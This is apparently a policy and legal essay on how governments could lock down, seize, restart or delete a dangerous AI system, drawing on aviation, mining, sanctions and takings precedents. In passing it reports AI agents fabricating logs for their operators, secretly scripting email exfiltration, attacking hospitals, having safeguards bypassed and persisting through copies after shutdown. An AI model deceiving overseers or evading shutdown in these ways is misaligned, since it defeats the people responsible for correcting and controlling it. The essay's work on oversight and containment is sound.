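Some users may need a little more time before a shutdown takes effect. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". An order against an AI model could similarly let a hospital finish a task or switch to an earlier version, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act contemplates. This exception makes sense only if the hospital's copy is not part of the danger. Stopping an agent also does not repair what it has done.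 In one of Perez's hypotheticals, an agent shuts down a country's desalination plants, and people would still lack drinking water after the agent stopped.

A hasty shutdown can destroy records that investigators need, because computers keep some information only in working memory, which is lost when the power goes off. Incident responders therefore often disconnect a machine from the network first and leave it running while they copy its memory and logs. This approach would suit an AI agent that needs the network to do harm, but someone at the site must be able to confirm that every connection is closed.

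The logs may also be false. In the Brown University hypothetical, the agent gives its operator fabricated records. Investigators should therefore compare the company's logs with records that the agent could not easily change, such as the cloud provider's bills, the network carriers' traffic data and the victims' logs.

Officials also have to make sure that a system stays off after they stop it. In July 2013 an engineer left a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied. Firefighters then put out a fire in the lead locomotive and, following railway instructions, shut it down. Perez recounts that this left nothing to maintain pressure in the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. To keep an AI system off, officials would have to cancel automatic restarts, replace passwords and keys, and limit who can load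 the weights again.

Finally, officials have to verify that the agent has stopped. A power meter can help confirm that computing has stopped in a particular building, but it can't detect copies elsewhere. OpenAI found a related checkpoint still in use nine days after it began its own shutdown. Officials would be wise to keep monitoring the victims' networks for the agent's activity for some time and to treat the first report of success as provisional.

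### What a seizure adds

An authority that seizes an AI system becomes responsible for keeping its weights safe. This is difficult because the files are small compared with their value. The published weights of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, are about 700 gigabytes and would fit on a single portable disk. Moving a developer's weights to a government building would give a spy or a disloyal employee a second place to steal them from.

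An authority that only wants to keep a model from running does not need its own copy. It could leave the encrypted weights where they are, seal the machines, and divide the decryption key so that neither the company nor the government could load the model alone. Dividing the key would also stop officials from secretly using the model for another purpose. These measures would not help if the company had hidden another copy or thieves had already stolen one.

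To operate the system, the authority needs, besides the weights, the software that runs them, suitable chips, administrator accounts, and any keys that connect the model to customers. Above all, it needs staff who know how the parts work together. Truman could ask the steel companies' presidents to keep managing their mills, and an AI developer's managers might cooperate in the same way. But the US government cannot ordinarily force engineers to stay in their jobs, and engineers who objected to the seizure could easily find work elsewhere.

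The Coreflood takedown is a small precedent for officials running a computer network they have taken over. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of home and office computers infected with malware that stole financial data. The replacement server sent infected computers a command to stop the malware, and had to keep sending it because the malware started again whenever a computer rebooted. Perez notes that such takedowns depend on investigators first identifying the infrastructure they need to disrupt.

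A government could probably keep a seized AI system switched off, but it might not be able to keep one running without the developer. Coreflood was simple enough for investigators to understand its commands, whereas a leading AI model serves millions of people and needs constant maintenance. Government laboratories have some relevant experience. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and did so. That is much easier than running a model for hospitals and businesses while fighting its developer in court.

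### When the system may run again

Aviation has the clearest procedure for a restart. As Perez describes it, the FAA's 737 MAX order set no date for the planes' return. Boeing first had to change the flight-control software, and regulators had to review the change and the new pilot training. The FAA lifted the general ban in November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft still needed the corrections before it could fly. The FAA did not require the accident investigation to end before the planes returned.

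AI developers may find it harder to prove that they have fixed the cause. Engineers could identify and rewrite a particular function in the 737 MAX. AI developers can test whether a known fault in a model has gone, but a related fault may remain. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, the company said the behavior might come from training meant to protect models against malicious instructions, but it was not certain. Fable 5 returned in July after Anthropic trained a filter against the bypass that somebody had demonstrated, but this did not guarantee protection against other bypasses.

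A workable restart rule would therefore require a plausible account of the cause, tests by someone other than the developer, and new credentials. The system could return first to a few users, with fewer permissions, so that officials could stop it again if the fault reappeared. This would be slower than a full restart, but it would not require proof of safety, which no developer can currently provide.

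Some models may never be safe enough to restart, and an authority might order their deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models built with unlawfully collected data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition algorithms trained on users' pictures. Perez points out that the commission relied on the company's sworn statement, because an outsider cannot readily confirm that nobody kept a copy. A sworn statement may be acceptable for a photo company, but it would be much weaker assurance for a model that a hostile government wanted to steal.

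### How often anyone has stopped a harmful AI system

Perez's study of past incidents gives some idea of which steps are likely to fail. It found no stop in about 80 percent of the incidents, which came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 incidents to develop his categories and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the rest independently. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

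In 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Of the 241 stops, companies decided on 76 themselves, agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and cloud companies or platforms cut off 34. Only 32 were automatic technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 of them, someone could have acted but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority to use an existing method or the technology itself was missing.

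| Incidents in which a possible stop was missing | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| **By kind of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **By autonomy of the system** | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 5 | 30 |

Legal authority was missing in four fifths of the 632 cases, but in only 5 of the 35 that involved agents. This suggests that a new emergency power would help most with harms such as fraud and biased scoring, and that agents need better technical controls first.

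The evidence about agents is thin, however. Of the 30 agents for which the technology was missing, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and 6 were software agents. In the vehicle cases, the missing technology was often a way to recognize a hazard in time, not a new way to switch off the car. For example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky in 2016, and the driver died. A group of software agents that attacks companies for three days is a different problem, and the study has too few such cases to show what would stop it.

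The overall figure of 80 percent should also be read with caution. The database contains only reported incidents, so a system that somebody stops quietly before it does harm is less likely to appear. Perez also did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. For instance, a California shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a small child, but he recorded no stop.

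Some of the coding is uncertain too. The models' codes matched in about 80 percent of cases on whether and how a system had stopped, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had set in advance. He also checked 24 of the harder cases where the codes matched, and changed 5. The split between legal and technical gaps depends partly on his decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thinks the missing element is reliable filtering would count many of those cases as technical gaps.

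### Preparing before an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalating risks in developers' safety frameworks. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory incident reports, and that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and rehearse their procedures for raising an alarm. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls remain essential but may not be enough, especially if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

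These recommendations mostly cover detection and the decision to act. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals also focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. A useful exercise would require the operators, network carriers and utilities to isolate a real test system within a fixed time. It might reveal problems that would not come up in a discussion among senior officials, such as outdated phone numbers or an unknown network connection.

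The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rehearsed an AI security incident with companies in June 2024, a year before the RAND report. RAND has since described its own "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises, in which participants act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. RAND is a research institute, not a government body, and participants in its exercises don't practice carrying out a shutdown.

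Governments also have to prepare for a stop that fails. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing in resilience beforehand to limit what a rogue system could attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, which strengthens the case for this spending. A hospital that can work for a few days without AI is better protected against a rogue agent, and officials can shut down its AI supplier with less risk to patients.

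## Legal safeguards on emergency orders

Lawmakers can reduce the risk of a mistaken or abusive emergency order with seven safeguards, listed here in the order they apply: a defined trigger, a standard of evidence, separate officials to declare the emergency and to act on it, a duty to use the least restrictive means, a time limit, prompt review, and a duty to report. American courts have been deciding for over a century how much of this protection can wait until after officials act.

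### Acting first and hearing the owner later

On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food immediately, without a hearing. The company refused, and the officials stopped its whole business. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the poultry would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing.

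The Court sided with the city, reasoning that a legislature may let officials destroy dangerous food without a hearing, since the food could kill people and a guard on the barrels might fail. But the inspectors' finding does not bind the owner, who can sue them afterwards and will win unless they prove that the food was bad. The Court also thought that closing the entire warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company's lawyer did not press the point. Similarly, an order against one dangerous model would be a poor reason to stop all of the developer's other work.

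The company had also complained that destroying the poultry would destroy the proof that it was wholesome. Deleting model weights would have the same effect, with less justification, because encrypted weights whose key is split among several holders are easier to guard than barrels in a warehouse. Deletion can therefore usually wait for a hearing.

American courts now decide what procedure the government owes with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. In 1972 officials concluded from medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled and stopped his benefits. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to two after weighing three factors:

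- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

Eldridge lost partly because disability benefits did not depend on financial need and partly because doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence. He had also been able to read his file and reply in writing before the payments stopped. Even a quite modest hearing can therefore have some value.

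The closest precedent for a lockdown is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn*, decided in 1981. The 1977 act at issue requires the Interior Secretary to halt a mine at once if a violation there creates an immediate danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a dam holding back coal waste collapsed in 1972 and killed 124 people. The operator can ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary must answer within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine.

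A district judge had blocked emergency orders under the mining law, partly because officials had overturned three of them on review, all against the same company. The judge also ruled that the Secretary had to answer within 24 hours instead of the law's five days. The Supreme Court reversed both rulings. It saw the overturned orders as evidence that the review procedure worked, but said a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act also sets a five-day deadline for an answer but lacks the mining law's 30-day expiry, one of that law's stronger protections.

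#### A lockdown and a seizure under the three factors

Suppose AI agents are breaking into hospitals and officials want to shut down the servers the agents run on. The developer has a serious interest in keeping its revenue, as do its customers in keeping the service. The risk of a mistake is also considerable, because officials have little experience with evidence about AI attacks. But the government has a very strong interest in preventing deaths, and the agents could continue their attacks while the parties argued. A court would probably allow the lockdown and require a prompt hearing afterwards, as in *Hodel*.

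Seizure is harder to justify than a lockdown. The private interest is greater because the owner could permanently lose exclusive control of its model weights. The government's additional interest may be small, because a lockdown has already stopped the agents. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee drew a similar distinction in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), between an order to stop mining and a case in which officials physically took control of property.

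Officials may need to seize property without a prior hearing if its owner could hide it. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court let Puerto Rican officials seize a yacht without a prior hearing, partly because someone could have sailed it away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it normally required notice and a hearing before the government seized a house, which the owner could not move out of reach. This distinction suggests that officials would have a stronger case for seizing model weights without a prior hearing than for seizing a data center, because weights are easier to move or hide.

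Together, the cases suggest that officials could lock down an AI system and seal its weights immediately, then hold a hearing before they seize or copy anything. They would need to skip the hearing only if the seal was unlikely to hold, for example because the developer was defying the order or a thief had access to the developer's network.

### When an order is worth its cost

A trigger should pick out the situations in which an emergency order does more good than harm. A simple way to think about this is to compare the order's expected benefit with its cost. An order is worth giving when

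p × e × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, e is the chance that the order works, H is the harm it would avert, and C is what the order costs everyone affected. Suppose a lockdown costs $1 billion in lost business and disrupted services, could avert $100 billion in harm, and has an even chance of working. Dividing $1 billion by half of $100 billion gives 2 percent, so the order is worthwhile if the danger is more than 2 percent likely to be real.

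The required probability rises quickly as the order becomes less likely to work.

| Chance that the order works (e) | Probability of danger required (p) |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 1% |
| 50% | More than 2% |
| 25% | More than 4% |
| 10% | More than 10% |
| 5% | More than 20% |
| 1% | Over 100%, so the order is never worth giving |

Officials could easily overlook this, because a frightening danger draws attention to H and p. Anthropic's best argument against the June directive amounted to a claim that e was low. If other public models could find the same software flaws, as the company said, withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented very little harm even if the danger was real. Copies of a model outside the government's reach also lower e.

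The formula treats the danger as either real or not, ignores who bears the cost, and assumes that the order causes no new disaster, such as a hospital losing software it needs. An official could include that last risk by adding it to C.

#### Why officials should not grade their own estimates

The threshold of 2 percent is low enough that a small error can make a bad order look justified. If the true probability is 0.5 percent and an official estimates 2.5 percent, the order looks worthwhile, but its expected benefit is only $250 million, a quarter of its cost.

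Officials' incentives can also bias their estimates of p. The public will blame them for a disaster they failed to stop, but will rarely notice when an unnecessary order destroys a business, so officials may overestimate p without being dishonest. An official whose own department relies on the model might underestimate p.

The estimate of harm is even easier to inflate. If an official puts H at $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the required probability falls to 0.02 percent, and almost any worrying test result would meet it. A statute could prevent this by setting a minimum probability that applies however large the possible harm is. People who think that AI could cause human extinction would object that a minimum rules out precautions against the worst outcomes. That objection has merit, but without a minimum, officials could invoke the emergency power in almost any situation by imagining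 a large enough disaster.

An outside body should therefore check the officials' estimate of the probability of danger, and later compare a series of such estimates with what happened. If officials always acted when the probability was exactly 2 percent, about 49 out of 50 orders would be false alarms, though every order would have been reasonable. A single false alarm is weak evidence of abuse, but a dozen orders based on estimates of 50 percent, with no danger confirmed in any of them, would be strong evidence.

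### From the formula to a legal test

A statute needs to refer to events that people can observe, because legislatures are unlikely to enact a formula and a company could not tell from one what it must avoid. The mining law's definition of imminent danger depends partly on whether a rational person would stay exposed to the danger for as long as it takes to fix. An AI statute could similarly allow an emergency order if agents have left their test environment or a model has obtained credentials nobody gave it, and if serious harm could follow before the ordinary procedure ends.

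The standard of evidence should be higher for those facts than for the forecast of harm. In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. If officials had to meet that standard for the forecast, they could not act on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the figures above, they would give up an expected benefit of $20 billion to save $1 billion. It makes more sense to require solid proof of what has happened, such as logs of the escape, and to accept a lower probability of disaster.

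Perez proposes that supervising authorities and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. Without that right, they would depend for that evidence on the company under suspicion or on a rival that could gain from the stop. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the statutory process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

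#### Who declares and who acts

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes an early safeguard, from the Roman Republic, against officials declaring emergencies for their own benefit. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. A consul could never appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist giving someone else these powers unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and none of the roughly ninety men who held the office in three centuries overstayed the limit.

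The separation behind the Roman office is still useful, although Ackerman does not think modern states could or should copy the office itself. An independent technical body could decide whether the trigger conditions have been met, and a minister could then decide whether to act. Banking regulators divided the work similarly on the night Banco Popular failed. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine that an incident had occurred, issue the order and rule on the company's first petition against it.

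The Cato Institute suggests in its October 2026 essay that a governor's emergency powers over AI could depend on findings by a technical body independent of the company involved. It gives AI disrupting a power grid as an example of a qualifying incident.

However, a second body would take time and might hesitate. A reasonable compromise would let the minister act alone for 48 hours, after which the order would lapse unless the technical body confirmed the finding. That body would need to be on call already and include people who can read a developer's logs, since two days is too short to assemble one.

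### The least restrictive means

The most widely cited international standard on emergency measures concerns human rights. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, lets a state suspend some of its obligations in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". A few protections, including the right to life and the ban on torture, always stay in force. Governments often used the clause as a pretext for suspending rights, so in 1984 the AAICJ, an American association of jurists, brought 31 experts to Siracusa, Italy, to define its limits.

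UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* sets conditions for suspending rights in an emergency. The danger must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic institutions that protect rights. Measures must be strictly necessary in their severity, duration and geographic scope. Officials must assess each measure individually and may not use an exceptional one if ordinary restrictions would be adequate. The state must justify its action under law, end it in the shortest time possible, and leave the ordinary courts able to hear complaints about the rights it can never suspend.

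The Siracusa Principles are not binding, and they apply only partly to AI orders. The covenant does not protect property or give rights to companies, so a developer could not rely on it to contest a lockdown. A user might argue that losing a chatbot restricted freedom of expression, but the covenant allows proportionate limits on expression for national security. The threshold of a threat to the life of the nation is also very high, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not come close to it. The principles are more useful as a checklist for drafting a statute, particularly their requirement to justify each measure separately.

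That requirement also corrects a weakness in the trigger rule, which tests only whether an order is better than doing nothing. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a danger that would cause $100 billion in losses. A full lockdown costs $1 billion and works half the time, while suspending only the agents' accounts costs $100 million and works 40 percent of the time. The lockdown passes the test with an expected net benefit of $1.5 billion, but suspending the accounts has a higher one, $1.9 billion. The lockdown costs $900 million more, and is the better choice only if the danger is more than 9 percent likely. Officials should therefore have to justify every step up from a milder measure, including the step from lockdown to seizure.

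The Cato Institute wants legislatures to apply this principle in advance, through statutes that list which emergency powers governors may use in an AI incident and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws. A ban on commandeering seems too strict, since the government may have to occupy a data center if its operator refuses to shut it down. A legislature could instead allow occupation for that purpose but forbid officials to operate the AI system or copy its weights.

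### Time limits and rising majorities

An emergency order is easiest to justify on its first day, when there has been no time to try alternatives. The Cato Institute proposes that a governor's declaration lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period such as 14 days. A ratified declaration would last for a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The institute points out that states adopted similar limits only after bitter disputes over Covid-19. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

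A simple majority may not be much of an obstacle if the executive's party controls the legislature. Ackerman's best-known proposal makes each renewal harder than the last. Commonweal describes it as a "supermajoritarian escalator", and The American Prospect gives these illustrative figures:

1. The president may act alone for a week or two.
2. A simple majority of both houses of Congress can then continue the emergency for two months.
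3. A further two months requires 60 percent.
4. The next two months require 70 percent.
5. Every later extension of two months requires 80 percent.

Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension, of up to three months, needs a majority vote, and any later extension needs 60 percent.

Ackerman designed the escalator for terrorism. He argues that an attack like that of September 11, 2001 does not threaten the survival of a stable democracy. In his view, the government's job is to reassure people by preventing a second attack, and the main danger is that panic leaves behind permanent restrictions and a government that "will be too strong in the long run". His design therefore allows quick action at first and then makes emergency powers steadily harder to extend. This reasoning suits serious but limited AI incidents,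 but it suits a runaway system that could kill millions much less well, because the state might need emergency powers for longer than 80 percent of legislators could agree to.

The escalator also works badly for faults that take a long time to repair. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. If Congress had first voted after two weeks, it would have had to vote ten times to keep the planes grounded that long, and seven of those votes would have required 80 percent. At any of those seven, 21 senators could have ended the grounding, whether or not Boeing had fixed the software.

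Legislatures could avoid this by requiring a larger majority each time they extend the emergency power, and by setting a separate rule for individual models. After the emergency ended, officials could keep a particular model offline only through an ordinary proceeding, with full notice, evidence and a hearing. This would keep an unrepaired model offline while ending officials' power to give orders without a hearing.

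France shows the risk that emergency powers will outlast the emergency. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* explains that when the post-2015 emergency laws were about to expire in 2017, Parliament made several of the powers permanent, including those to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship. A time limit does not prevent this, but it does force legislators to vote for it openly.

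#### Objections to a special emergency regime

Ackerman anticipates the criticism that a convenient emergency power will tempt officials to use it for moderate crises. American judges have mostly managed without such a power by tolerating exceptional measures during a crisis and condemning them years later. He thinks this works only if emergencies come once or twice in a lifetime. He also rejects a suggestion from the law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet that officials should openly break the law when they must and then ask the public to forgive them, because he fears that officials who treated lawbreaking as a virtue would keep doing it.

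Two replies appeared in the same journal. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object to the idea that a democracy should set aside its ordinary constitutional rules in a grave emergency. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, criticizes the plan because it would let the state detain people without individual grounds for suspicion. Cole's objection has less force for AI orders, which mostly affect property and services, but an order that confined a company's engineers to the building or forced them to work would be open to the same objection.

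### Review and secret evidence

Officials can also use the trigger figures to help decide whether to hear the developer before an order takes effect. Suppose again that the danger is 5 percent likely, and that a full day's hearing would reduce the order's chance of success from 50 to 40 percent. The delay would cost $500 million on average. If the hearing caught 30 percent of false alarms, it would save about $285 million, so officials should act first. If a one-hour call with the developer instead reduced the chance of success by one percentage point and caught 10 percent of false alarms, it would cost $50 million and save $95 million. A short call is therefore often worth making, unless the warning would help a thief or an AI agent escape.

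Review afterwards has to be fast too. A small developer without revenue might not survive the 55 days that *Youngstown* took. The mining law's five days is a better target for a first decision, preferably by a judge or an official who had no part in the order.

A hearing is of little use to a company that does not know the government's evidence against it. The leading American case on this problem is *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014). In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted access to the sites, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Neither gave the company the evidence or a chance to answer it.

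The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could challenge the procedure and that the order had deprived it of property without due process. The court ruled that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the opinion, dissented 12 years later in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

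The ruling helped Ralls very little. It did not entitle foreign investors to classified information, the law firm Morgan Lewis notes. On remand, a judge ordered CFIUS to disclose its unclassified material, accept a written rebuttal and send the president an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. But Ralls still had to sell, Mondaq reports.

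*Ralls* is also an imperfect guide to emergencies, because the law gave CFIUS and the president up to 90 days to decide. But it probably entitles an AI developer to see the unclassified part of the government's case soon after an order. In June 2026 that might have included a description of the harm officials feared. If all the important evidence was classified, the developer could still have to guess at the government's reasons. Britain addresses this problem with special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance. They see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, but generally cannot discuss the evidence with that party. An AI statute could add a technical expert with the same clearance, since a lawyer alone may not be able to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

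### The duty to report

Reporting requires the least of the government in an emergency and makes several other safeguards possible. The Supreme Court left open in *Hodel* a challenge based on a pattern of abuse, but challengers cannot show a pattern if the government keeps its orders secret. The public could read the June letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it.

A useful report on an emergency order would record the finding that prompted it, the estimated probability and severity of the harm, the milder measures that officials rejected, and what happened afterwards. Officials could give the sensitive parts to a legislative committee and publish the rest. Reviewers can later check whether officials exaggerate only if the officials recorded their estimates at the time.

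Other countries also need to know when a government issues an emergency order against an AI system. The Siracusa Principles require a state that suspends treaty rights to notify the other parties immediately and give its reasons. An emergency order can cut off foreign hospitals and companies from an AI system within hours, so a similar duty would give their governments a chance to arrange replacements.

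### Orders that begin with an international body

An owner has fewer protections when the order comes from an international body, but the *Kadi* cases show how a court can still intervene. In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaida. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Kadi did not receive the evidence against him, and the UN had no independent tribunal to hear an appeal.

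He sued in the EU's courts and lost at first, but in September 2008 the European Court of Justice held that EU courts must test an EU measure against fundamental rights even if it carries out a Security Council resolution. The judges accepted that the authorities could freeze his money without warning, because he might otherwise have moved it. But they found that the authorities should have given him their reasons as soon as possible afterwards and had never done so. The Court annulled the freeze as it applied to him but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

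The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again in November 2008. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him a second time, because none of the allegations against him was supported well enough to justify the freeze. It held that the authorities must show a sufficiently solid factual basis for at least one of their reasons, and that the listed person does not have to disprove them. If the authorities will not show secret evidence to the judges, the judges must decide without it. This protects the owner better than *Ralls*, because the government cannot win with evidence that no judge has seen.

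The Court could cancel the UN listing's effect within the EU, but not the listing itself. An international lockdown order would be similarly vulnerable if the treaty behind it offered no credible review. Courts in one host state might refuse to enforce the order while a data center operator elsewhere complied, and a model with copies in both places would keep running. The designers of an international AI body therefore have a practical reason to include a fair hearing, apart from any concern for developers.

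#### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council responded to such criticism in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer whom people on the Al-Qaida sanctions list can petition for removal. The Ombudsperson normally spends four months gathering information from governments and two more discussing the case with the petitioner, then reports to the sanctions committee. After such a review, the committee removed Kadi's name in October 2012, 11 years after listing him.

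At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and any committee member could block a removal. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Security Council. The office still cannot compel governments to share secret intelligence, and in 2013 the Court of Justice found that the procedure did not provide effective judicial protection.

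Six months is far too long for a commercial AI model, but the reversed rule could work on a timetable of days. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, could let a developer petition an independent reviewer with access to the model's test results. If the reviewer recommended ending a lockdown, the lockdown would end unless the American and Chinese governments both agreed to continue it. Neither government alone could then keep a rival's developer shut down, or free its own developer without the reviewer's support.

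## Who pays and who answers once a system is seized

A review body can lift a wrongful order, but that does not compensate anyone for the losses the order caused. The owner may want money for the lost use of its property, and people harmed by the system or its shutdown may want damages. No government has yet seized an AI system, so the precedents come from coal mines, banks and peacekeeping missions.

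### Taking possession and forbidding use

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Justia's *When Property is Taken* explains that, traditionally, a government must pay for property it needs for a public purpose, but usually owes nothing when it uses its police power to stop an owner from using property harmfully. On that basis, the government would have to compensate the owner for seizing an AI system but not for locking it down, although courts have made exceptions in both directions.

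An authority can take possession of a site without replacing anyone who works there. In May 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered his interior secretary to take over coal mines, including the Pewee Coal Company's, to prevent a nationwide strike. Mine officials had to run the mines as agents of the government, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property". In 1951 all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this was a taking, but they disagreed about compensation. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 in just over five months, and a lower court had awarded it $2,241.26, mainly for higher wages that the government had ordered. Four justices thought that a government running a business must bear the losses as any owner would. Four others would have paid nothing, because Pewee had not shown that the seizure left it worse off. Justice Stanley Reed cast the deciding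 vote for the award because he thought the government should pay for losses its own decisions had caused.

The owner of a profitable business will want its lost earnings as well as rent. In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it for over three years. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. A jury awarded it $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for unusual wear. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government also owed the company for its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and the customers' loyalty, to the extent that a buyer would have paid for them. The owner must prove this value with solid evidence. The Court suggested measuring it by what the routes would have added to net earnings each year. The dissenters objected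 that the Army had no use for the customers, but the majority based compensation on the owner's loss.

Owners have recovered much less when officials closed a business without taking possession. The wartime order that shut the gold mines was in force from October 1942 to June 1945, and the government estimated that compensation could cost $30 million to $60 million. In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court awarded none, because officials had not occupied or used the mines and the losses were incidental to a lawful regulation.

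The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because land recovers its value when a ban ends. Courts must weigh the circumstances, including the owner's expectations and the length of the ban. The majority accepted that a ban longer than a year might deserve special skepticism. Three dissenting justices argued that a government that forbids all use of land for years has in effect taken a lease on it.

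The majority's reasoning about land does not fit AI models well. A leading model could be obsolete after 32 months, so its developer could argue that the lockdown had permanently destroyed the model's value. The government would reply by citing the Court's 1992 statement that owners of movable property should expect new regulation to make it worthless on occasion.

#### Destruction, evidence and unlawful orders

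Owners may get nothing even when officials deliberately destroy their property. On December 31, 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, US Army engineers demolished oil terminals belonging to Caltex and other companies. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles but not the terminals. The US Supreme Court upheld this in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952) because the Army had destroyed the terminals to keep them from the enemy, not to use them itself. The Court compared the case to pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Deleting a model's weights before a hostile government could steal them would be similar, but taking the weights so that the Army could run the model would not.

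Courts have not settled how far this rule applies in peacetime. In 2020 police in McKinney, Texas, badly damaged Vicki Baker's house while pursuing an armed fugitive. A federal appeals court denied her compensation, ruling that none is due when damage is "objectively necessary" to prevent imminent harm to people, the ABA Journal reports. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, but Justice Sotomayor (2024) noted in *Vicki Baker v. City of McKinney, Texas* that the issue had divided the appeals courts.

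The government may also owe nothing when officials seize property to enforce the law. Customs agents at Dulles airport kept a relief worker's laptop for about ten weeks, during which its hard drive failed and destroyed much of his business software. The Federal Circuit held in *Kam-Almaz v. United States* (2012) that this was not a taking. An AI developer whose servers the government held as evidence could lose a similar claim. Echeverria, in *What Is a Physical Taking?*, doubts that an absolute rule requires the government to pay whenever it physically takes property, although the Supreme Court often says it must. *Per Se Non-Takings*, a law review article, finds a wide range of cases in which courts categorically reject claims for compensation.

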